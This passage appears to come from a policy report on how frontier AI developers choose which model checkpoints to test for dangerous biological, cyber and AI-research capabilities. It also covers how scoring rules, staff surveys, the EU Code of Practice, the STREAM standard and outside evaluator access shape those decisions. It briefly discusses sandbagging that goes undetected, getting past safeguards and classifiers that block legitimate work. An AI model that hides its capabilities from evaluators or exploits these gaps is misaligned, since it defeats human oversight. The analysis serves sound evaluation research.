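The figures are therefore most likely standard deviations, though they could be 95% margins. Either way, the trial can't rule out an uplift above 2.8 for Opus 4. It rules out such an uplift for Sonnet 4 only if the figures are standard deviations, and even then only for the checkpoint that Anthropic tested.

### Why only Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards

If Anthropic had simply compared the measured uplift with 2.8, both models would have stayed at ASL-2. But its policy required the stricter standard for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below the capability threshold. Anthropic considered Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out the capability. Deloitte's experts had also found substantially more risk in parts of acquiring a weapon, and one of the two virology scores was above the rule-in cutoff.

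Anthropic called the decision precautionary and reserved the right to relax the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It had been preparing ASL-3 since the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it predicted that its next model might well need the standard. Ho and Berg agree that the precaution was largely justified, but they think the tests show only that language models could plausibly enable amateurs to build bioweapons, and don't provide strong evidence that they can.

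For Sonnet 4, Anthropic decided that the model had not improved enough to need ASL-3. On the updated rubric, an uplift of 1.70 was therefore low enough for ASL-2 and 2.53 was too high, but Anthropic never said where between them it drew the line. This makes it hard to judge how much the earlier, probably weaker checkpoint of Sonnet 4 mattered. The answer depends on which rule Anthropic would have applied to the final model:

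| What would have led to ASL-3 | Score needed with the final Sonnet 4 | Gain over the tested checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A measured uplift above 2.8 | 70% | 28 points |
| The same score as Opus 4 | 63% | 21 points |
| A 95% interval that reaches 2.8 | 48% | 6 points |

The last row treats the ± figures as standard deviations.

A gain of 21 or 28 points is very unlikely, because it would have made Sonnet 4 at least as helpful as the stronger Opus 4. A gain of 6 points is more plausible, though it would still be a large difference between two checkpoints of one model. The rise in uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, a whole model generation, amounted to only about 4 points on this scale.

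Other evidence supported Anthropic's decision. Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Sonnet 4's virology scores were below the rule-in cutoff, though not low enough to rule the capability out. Testing an earlier checkpoint therefore probably did not change the outcome. But if Anthropic had required the whole 95% interval to be below 2.8, it would have needed to test the final model, because the tested checkpoint had a margin of only about 6 points.

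### Choosing a score that an attacker could reach

Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4, the next level up, for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. One test used unusual questions about modifying harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37, compared with 0.41 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic treated a score in line with the older model's as weak evidence against ASL-4. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised the scores to 0.81 for Opus 4 and 0.74 for Sonnet 4.

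Scoring by the best of 30 answers would have suggested a large jump in ability. Anthropic used the average because the answers are hard to check and an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 was right. The scoring rule made far more difference here than the choice between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, since Sonnet 4's best answers scored well above Opus 4's average.

### When the tests no longer rule anything out

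By February 2026, many of Anthropic's cutoffs were no longer useful for its strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which describes a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance for ruling this out, so the tests could no longer rule it out. The scores didn't show that the model had crossed the threshold, because the tests covered much shorter tasks than a researcher's job.

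Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 technical employees. The company asked them whether three months of work on tools and the surrounding software would probably let Opus 4.6 fully replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers, partly because several had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the final count as 0 of 16.

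The follow-up was reasonable, but it could only lower the number of positive answers. Anthropic does not report asking the other eleven people whether they had misunderstood the question or wanted to reconsider. Before the follow-up, 31% of the answers were positive. If the 16 were a random sample, even a count of zero would be compatible with up to 17% of staff holding the view. The choice of staff also matters, because heavy users know the model's abilities better but may do work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on heavy users, while this one deliberately included people in other roles.

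Surveys also make it harder to measure how the choice of model version affects the result. An evaluator can run a coding test on two checkpoints and compare the scores, but employees form an opinion over time, through whatever tools they use, and can't easily say how a slightly different checkpoint would have changed it. Their answers also depended on the configuration they had in mind, since some thought that Opus 4.6 with much better software around it could already cross the threshold.

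Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower cutoff on all six of a set of computational biology tasks, and Anthropic no longer considered its automated biology tests useful for ruling out the next biological threshold. It turned to expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. The automated tests had covered many checkpoints, but the red-teaming and trials used one earlier helpful-only version, so the conclusion came to depend more on that version.

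Anthropic defended this choice by comparing the version's automated scores with those of the released model, much like a bridging test. A test that no longer rules out a capability can still be used for this comparison if scores aren't near the maximum. For instance, Opus 4.6 scored about 0.60 on the creative biology questions, which leaves room for a stronger version to score higher. Anthropic did not publish the comparison, so readers can't tell how large a difference it could have missed.

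In one of the trials, the result was far enough from the cutoff that the choice of model version probably didn't matter. Experts with doctorates wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each. Fewer failures meant a more helpful model. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. Anthropic originally treated fewer than 4.5 as an important warning sign but lowered the cutoff to 1.8 after consulting experts. A stronger version would have had to prevent about 5 of the 6.6 failures to cross the new cutoff, but only about 2 to cross the old one.

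However, the trial is a poor way to compare models. Participants with the older Opus 4.5 made only 5.6 critical failures, but they had four days, one more than those with Opus 4.6. The difference in failures may come from the extra day, the particular version used or chance.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

It was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 had crossed Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold for AI research, but Anthropic met the threshold's two safeguard requirements without deciding that it had. The model already had ASL-3 security, and Anthropic prepared a report arguing in detail that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. A slightly higher score from another checkpoint would therefore have changed little in practice.

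Anthropic now does something similar with CB-1, the lower of its two biological thresholds. In July 2026, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Opus 5 had crossed CB-1. It applied the matching safeguards anyway, because Opus 5 was broadly more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 that already had them. Anthropic had extended these safeguards to its mid-sized Sonnet models since September 2025, when only the Opus 4 family had them. It now says that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the matching safeguards are in place, and that it may then discuss the question in less detail.

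OpenAI followed the same logic when it treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. A higher score from another checkpoint could still raise the biology rating, but not the cybersecurity rating, because Critical is the highest level.

This kind of precaution removes the incentive to search for a checkpoint with a low score. It also protects against the mistake that Anthropic risked with Sonnet 4, because a stronger final version would already have the safeguards. However, classifiers sometimes block legitimate work, and the public may learn less about what the model can do. Some risk also remains, and it grows with capability, because a more skilled model would do more damage if someone got past the classifiers. Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk at the CB-1 level as low but not negligible.

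### The next threshold

Once a developer assumes that its models have crossed one threshold, the choice of version matters mainly for judging whether they have crossed the next. For Anthropic's recent models, the next threshold is CB-2, which covers help with novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold.

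Any error in the earlier judgement carries over into this reasoning. Some of the evidence that Mythos 5.1 was weak came from a helpful-only checkpoint whose faults may have been worse than the released model's. If the released Mythos 5.1 was closer to CB-2 than Anthropic thought, a model that differs from it only modestly could be closer too. Although Anthropic considered Opus 5.5 below CB-2, it limited the possible harm by giving the model the expanded biological safeguards introduced with Claude Fable 5.

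For models that don't advance the state of the art, Anthropic may also skip slow work such as uplift trials because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment. Instead, it compared Opus 5 with the earlier Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about as well on the automated tests and slightly better on some, but Anthropic cited other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this area. Such comparisons save effort, but they make it more important to choose the right version of the model used for comparison.

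For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again asked teams to draft scientific plans with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, quotes results from the system card. Graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentary agrees that the model is below CB-2 but objects that Anthropic didn't say what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a stronger checkpoint would have changed the decision.

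The commentary disagrees with Anthropic about AI research, where the result was closer to a stated threshold. Anthropic looks for signs that AI has doubled the pace of its development for a sustained period. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but the commentary argues that nobody can be confident of that given METR's estimate.

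This dispute involves three model versions. METR received an early relative of Mythos 5.2 for testing, which was better at AI research than the released version, but its estimate was for a different, internal model. The internal model and the released one were reasonably close in ability, according to the commentary, but with an estimate of 1.9, a small difference could determine whether the result is above or below 2.

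A decision about the risk of AI speeding up a company's research has to start from the strongest model in internal use, not the release candidate. The speedup comes from the models the company's own staff use, which may be stronger than anything it sells, so releasing a weaker model to the public would not change the pace of research.

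## What company policies, law and reporting standards require

Developers themselves made most of the choices described so far, including which version to test, how hard to try to elicit its abilities, and which score to act on. Outside rules limit these choices only loosely. Some of the rules are laws, some bind only the companies that signed up to them, and others are recommendations that a developer can ignore.

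### Company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and has revised it several times, from the first version in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026. A company can therefore drop an inconvenient rule from its own policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. The Institute also found that the published policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

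A policy's burden of proof can affect which model versions a company tests, even if the policy doesn't list versions to test. The rule that led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, which gave it a reason to test strong versions. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 also has sections on how the company selects outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, when they do their work and what access they get.

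OpenAI used similar reasoning for Astra. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August before Astra's release, reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI based this finding on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Testing an unfinished version did not seriously weaken the finding, though it would have seriously weakened a conclusion that Astra was safe.

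In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators. It has chapters on model reporting and on input from outside experts. OpenAI's announcement (2026) said the new framework shows how the company's practices fit legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can presumably change those extra practices without breaking any law.

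Google DeepMind (2025) describes its assessments as "holistic", meaning that it identifies risks, analyses the model's capabilities and decides explicitly whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels alongside its Critical Capability Levels in some domains. The decision on acceptable risk is an expert judgement, so outsiders can't reproduce it from the published scores or tell how much a higher score from another checkpoint would have affected it.

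### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about elicitation than about model versions. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign it must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both the abilities of potential attackers and the model's expected use.

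The Code lists fine-tuning, tools and extra computing time as examples of such methods, so a signatory doesn't have to use all of them. The requirement to match potential attackers is stricter. If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can fine-tune them, so the developer would find it hard to justify an evaluation without fine-tuning.

The Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, without specifying in detail what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to work this out from the rest of the text. The table separates the duties they describe from their own inferences:

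| Part of the Code | Duty of signatories | What Charnock and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | After release, give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning | Evaluators probably need checkpoints and other versions before release too |
| Appendix 3.2 | Use state-of-the-art elicitation | Developers may offer special kinds of fine-tuning or a view of the model's internal states, to reduce the risk of undetected sandbagging |
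| Appendix 3.3 | Assess whether safeguards work, including when someone attacks them | Evaluators may need to fine-tune the model and try to jailbreak it |
| Appendix 3.4 | Give evaluation teams the system prompt, training data and past results where appropriate, and usually at least 20 business days | 20 business days is the minimum for outside evaluators |

The inference from Measure 3.5 matters most for the choice of version. Charnock and colleagues reason that handing over a version without safeguards is about as burdensome and risky before release as after it. This is plausible for the security risk but less convincing for the burden, because staff are often busiest just before a release and the model may still be changing. After release, evaluators can at least test the exact weights that customers use, but by then it is too late to influence the decision to release them. Charnock and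 colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

Together, these duties require evidence about both a version with few safeguards and the safeguards themselves. This is close to the argument for testing a model before and after safeguards are added. The duties concern how thoroughly a developer tests, and none sets a rule for combining the scores of several versions.

### State laws and Chinese standards

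For the United States, the Future of Life Institute cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315. Under the wording the institute quotes, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must do so before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

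The quoted clauses cover assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework. They therefore require the developer to report what it did, but leave the choice of version and scoring rule to its policy. In the earlier example with three versions of one model, a summary based on the release candidate would rule out the biology risk, but one based on the maximum rule would not. Either would seem to count as a summary of the results.

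It is also unclear when an update becomes a substantial modification, so a series of small updates might never require a new summary.

China has no binding national rules that explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models, according to the Institute. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangerous capabilities such as helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, but its detailed requirements focus on cyberattacks. It would require evaluators to document their methods and analyse false negatives and false positives, so they would have to consider whether a model scored low because it refused or because they tested a weak version. The draft is only a recommendation, and the Institute considers its final scope uncertain.

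### The STREAM reporting standard

Companies' promises to publish results are broad. OpenAI has promised to disclose the scope of its testing and the reasons for a deployment decision, and Anthropic has promised to release key information about its evaluations, apart from sensitive details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise, voluntary checklist of 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, based on consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of the criteria have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit.

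These criteria bear most directly on the choice of version and score:

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested, 3(i) | Name the versions used in each test, and state whether any was identical to the deployed one and whether its safeguards were complete | If the developer tested only other versions, also estimate how their capability differs from the deployed version's |
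| Safeguards, 3(ii) | List the safeguards active in each test and state whether evaluators tried to bypass them | Describe how hard they tried, or explain why they didn't |
| Elicitation, 3(iii) | List the prompting and sampling methods, the tools and any fine-tuning | Give details, including the fine-tuning data and the limits on time or tokens |
| Scores, 4(i) | Give the most suitable summary of the scores, usually the mean, the maximum or both | Explain the choice |
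| Other conditions, 4(iii) | Give results with different safeguards or tools, or state that there are none | Give the scores in a form that readers can compare |

To get full credit under STREAM for reporting the version tested, a developer can run both the tested and released versions on a benchmark that is not yet saturated, which amounts to a bridging test. A short description of how the versions differ is also acceptable, so OpenAI's brief remark about how the released o3-mini differed from the tested checkpoint might have been nearly enough. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests but doesn't assess whether the tests were good.

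They recommend testing versions both with and without safeguards, since relying on only one could be misleading. For example, on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version of o1 with safeguards scored higher than the version without them.

The criterion on scores makes it harder to hide a dangerous result behind an average. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean to show how a model typically behaves and the maximum to show its most worrying result. In their invented example of good reporting, a model averages 47.3% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and its best run reaches 68.8%. Whether that is surprising depends on the number of runs, which another criterion covers. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of 10 runs would average about 60%, and the best of 30 about 64%.

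The same example shows how much testing conditions can matter. The invented model averages 47.3% with standard elicitation and 52.6% with better agent software. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets more computing time and the best of five answers is counted. A developer with a rule-out cutoff of 60% could rule out the capability under the first two conditions but not the third. Readers of a report that gave only one of these scores could not tell how close the decision was.

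STREAM has no separate criterion for combining scores from several versions, though its other criteria partly cover this. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave the highest biology score that any checkpoint reached. To meet the standard in full, Anthropic would have to name the checkpoint behind each score and explain why it chose the maximum. It would not have to publish the other checkpoints' scores or say whether it had retested the highest scorer, so readers still couldn't tell whether the highest score was typical or lucky.

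STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lets a developer leave out details that could help an attacker, such as how an evaluator got past a safeguard. In return, the developer must show those details to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party. The standard's first version covers only benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on red-teaming and trials with human participants, so it is less useful for the most capable models. Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4.6, for example, relied heavily on those two methods.

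### How three reports compared with the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. Two of the researchers usually graded each test independently, and the third helped settle disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

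None of the reports met the criterion on elicitation, so readers could not tell whether a low score reflected the model's limits or a lack of effort by the evaluators. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers may have withheld details to avoid helping attackers or competitors, and suggest showing those details to a third party instead.

Coverage of the other criteria was uneven. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers. For their best-documented tests, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Sixteen of the criteria were each met, in full or in part, by at least one report, so developers could improve considerably by copying each other.

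One of the examples shows how a scoring rule can hide the difference between two models. On an early form of SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI asked o3 and the older o1 to pick a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them with its recommended method, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. A bridging test in that format could have made the two models look equally capable when o3 was better.

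None of the reports stated in advance what combination of results would have changed its conclusion about risk. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds but kept them internal. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests without explaining how they would combine. Someone reading the Opus 4 report could see that the model had passed some thresholds and missed others, but not which combination would have been enough to change the conclusion. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative list that a developer could later revise, because a fixed formula might be premature.

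Their comparison covers only three reports from the spring of 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed. All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were grading the companies against their own standard, and they accept that other readers might grade differently. They have the impression that reporting has become more detailed.

### Which developers test helpful-only versions

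The tables of the Future of Life Institute offer a rougher but broader comparison. Its 2025 table covered seven developers and its 2026 index covers nine. They record what developers reported about helpful-only versions or similar versions with fewer refusals:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested | Tested for CBRN and AI research |
| OpenAI | Tested | Given to outside researchers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
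| Google DeepMind | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Meta | None mentioned | Tested for CBRN and social engineering |
| xAI | No tests reported | Tested for several dangerous capabilities |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | No tests reported | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek | No tests reported | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | None mentioned |
| Mistral | Not covered | None mentioned |

Meta's practice changed most clearly. Its report on Llama 3.1 did not make clear which version it tested for CBRN risks. For Muse Spark, the model in the 2026 index, Meta tested the model itself, a helpful-only version and the finished Meta AI product. It rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, so readers can see how much the product's safety depends on its safeguards. However, Meta ran some sensitive tests without outside tools and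 describes those results as a lower-bound estimate.

A developer marked "None mentioned" in the table may still have tested such a version, and one marked "Tested" may not have tested it thoroughly. The 2026 index lists no fine-tuning on dangerous subjects among the elicitation methods of any of the nine developers. The 2025 table lists none for Anthropic or OpenAI either. The index covers each company's main model, so it leaves out OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

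The Institute also recorded whether each company released the version that went through the final round of safety tests. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai did, though this means little for Z.ai, which published no details of its tests. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round but described the changes. Disclosing them is better than not doing so, but readers still have to judge whether the earlier results apply to the released version.

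The documents for Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also differ in which versions of the model were tested. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests on a representative launch checkpoint and on one that refused less often. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for cybersecurity with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning. The model did significantly worse with Deep Think. If Google had tested only that mode, assuming that more reasoning always helps, it would have underestimated the model's skill.

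In both configurations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, an early warning, but Google judged it below the Critical Capability Level. For more detail on the evaluations, the model card refers readers to a report on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so they have to rely partly on a document about a different model to learn how Google elicited the newer model's abilities.

Differences in the number of attempts make it hard to compare developers' scores. In 2025, Anthropic reported pass@30 on some cybersecurity challenges and OpenAI pass@12. If a model had a 5% chance of solving any given challenge on each independent attempt, it would score about 79% under Anthropic's measure and 46% under OpenAI's.

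The number of attempts also affects the estimate. OpenAI estimated pass@12 for GPT-5.5 from 16 attempts per challenge. One success in 16 attempts gives an estimate of 75%, compared with 40% for one success in 30. The Institute's own index lists Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4.7 on Cybench, a set of security challenges, as pass@10 in one place and as pass@1 with 10 trials in another. If the model solved a challenge once in 10 trials, its score on that challenge would be 100% under the first measure and 10% under the second.

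### Conflicting accounts in the Mythos 5.1 card

Even a detailed report can mislead readers about which model version was tested. In its summary of the biology findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes all the evaluations to the final checkpoint, although several scores came from an earlier, helpful-only checkpoint.

Someone who read only the summary could draw two wrong conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final version could solve 80% of the tasks in a test but refuses a quarter of those, so it scores 60%. The earlier helpful-only checkpoint scores 78%, and Anthropic publishes that figure. A reader who thinks the 78% belongs to the final version will assume that the model refuses very little, when refusals lower its score by 20 points. The reader will also slightly underestimate what someone with the weights could achieve by removing the refusals, which is 80%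 rather than 78%.

Experts who worked with the helpful-only checkpoint reported large numerical errors and overconfident plans, and Anthropic thought these faults might be more pronounced in that checkpoint than in Mythos 5.1. But the summary reads as if the experts had observed these faults in Mythos 5.1 itself. This also matters for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic later judged partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1.

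The inconsistency doesn't mean Anthropic's conclusion was wrong, and readers can detect it only because Anthropic disclosed that it used the earlier checkpoint. STREAM addresses this kind of error by requiring developers to label each evaluation with the model versions used, though they may describe those versions once for the whole report. Adding a column to the results table would have met this requirement.

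### Access for outside evaluators

Better labels help only if readers trust the developer to have chosen and described its versions honestly. Outside evaluators can check this, but they depend on the developer for the versions they test. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query checkpoints and helpful-only versions, read the model's raw reasoning and switch classifiers on or off | Minor updates and low-risk models |
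| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model on their own data, control how it samples its answers and see the probabilities it gives to words | Models with much greater capabilities |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal states, and choose the objective for fine-tuning | Very large advances, or releases that depend on the results |

Access at AL1 would let an evaluator check whether a low score came from refusals. AL2 would also let the evaluator test an adversarially fine-tuned version. Even at AL3, the developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators work through a controlled interface or on its premises. An evaluator could check a developer's published score by querying the final weights with the classifiers off, without having a copy of the model.

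Companies already do some of this. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave outside researchers checkpoints that refused requests less often. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had also let outsiders fine-tune an earlier model on their own data, but no outside evaluator had tried full access to the internal states of a closed model. They think the leading companies could achieve AL2 now.

The most serious objection to giving evaluators more access is security. An evaluator with a helpful-only version could use it to plan a cyberattack. Someone with fine-tuning access could produce a list of methods that bypass the safeguards, which would help attackers if it leaked. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry trade secrets from one to another.

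Charnock and colleagues reply that companies in other industries already share sensitive material with inspectors. Developers could screen staff, require nondisclosure agreements, log everything an evaluator does, and give each evaluator a temporary account with only the access needed for the task. These measures would make theft harder, but evaluators would still know what they had learned. Charnock and colleagues first describe the risks of access similar to AL2 as "more significant" than those of simple querying, and later say AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Their reassurance therefore depends on how well a company applies the safeguards.

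Nondisclosure agreements can also keep information from the public. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its published account of its review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. An agreement that protects technical secrets could also prevent an evaluator from reporting that it had received a weaker version than the one the developer released. To avoid this, the agreement could give evaluators an explicit right to publish which version they tested, how long they had it and whether they consider their access sufficient.

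STREAM proposes that a third party can make a statement about results that are too sensitive to publish. The statement's usefulness depends on what the third party has seen. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gave METR some useful context, but it came from the company under evaluation. An independent evaluator who had seen the internal results could have checked which model versions produced them.

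Another objection is the burden on developers, who need staff to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the evaluators. These may be the same people who are preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using common standards so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail. They also argue that the benefits might outweigh the burden, since companies often choose to have outside assessments that no law requires. But companies that find the present, limited kind of assessment worthwhile may not accept the burden of AL2 or AL3.

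Outside evaluators often have little time. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the 20 business days in the Code. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access could partly make up for a short evaluation. For example, an evaluator who can see the probability of each answer needs fewer repeated attempts to estimate how often the model answers correctly. But they caution that one kind of access can't generally replace another, and that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access.

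More time creates another problem, because the developer may change the model considerably during those 20 days, leaving the evaluators with results for a version that nobody will use. A developer could avoid this by freezing the model for four weeks, but that would delay the release and could be expensive. Alternatively, the evaluators could spend, say, 15 days on a near-final version and the last five on the release candidate, repeating the tests whose results were closest to a cutoff. This would work only if the developer agreed not to change the weights during the last five days, or to give the evaluators more time if it did.
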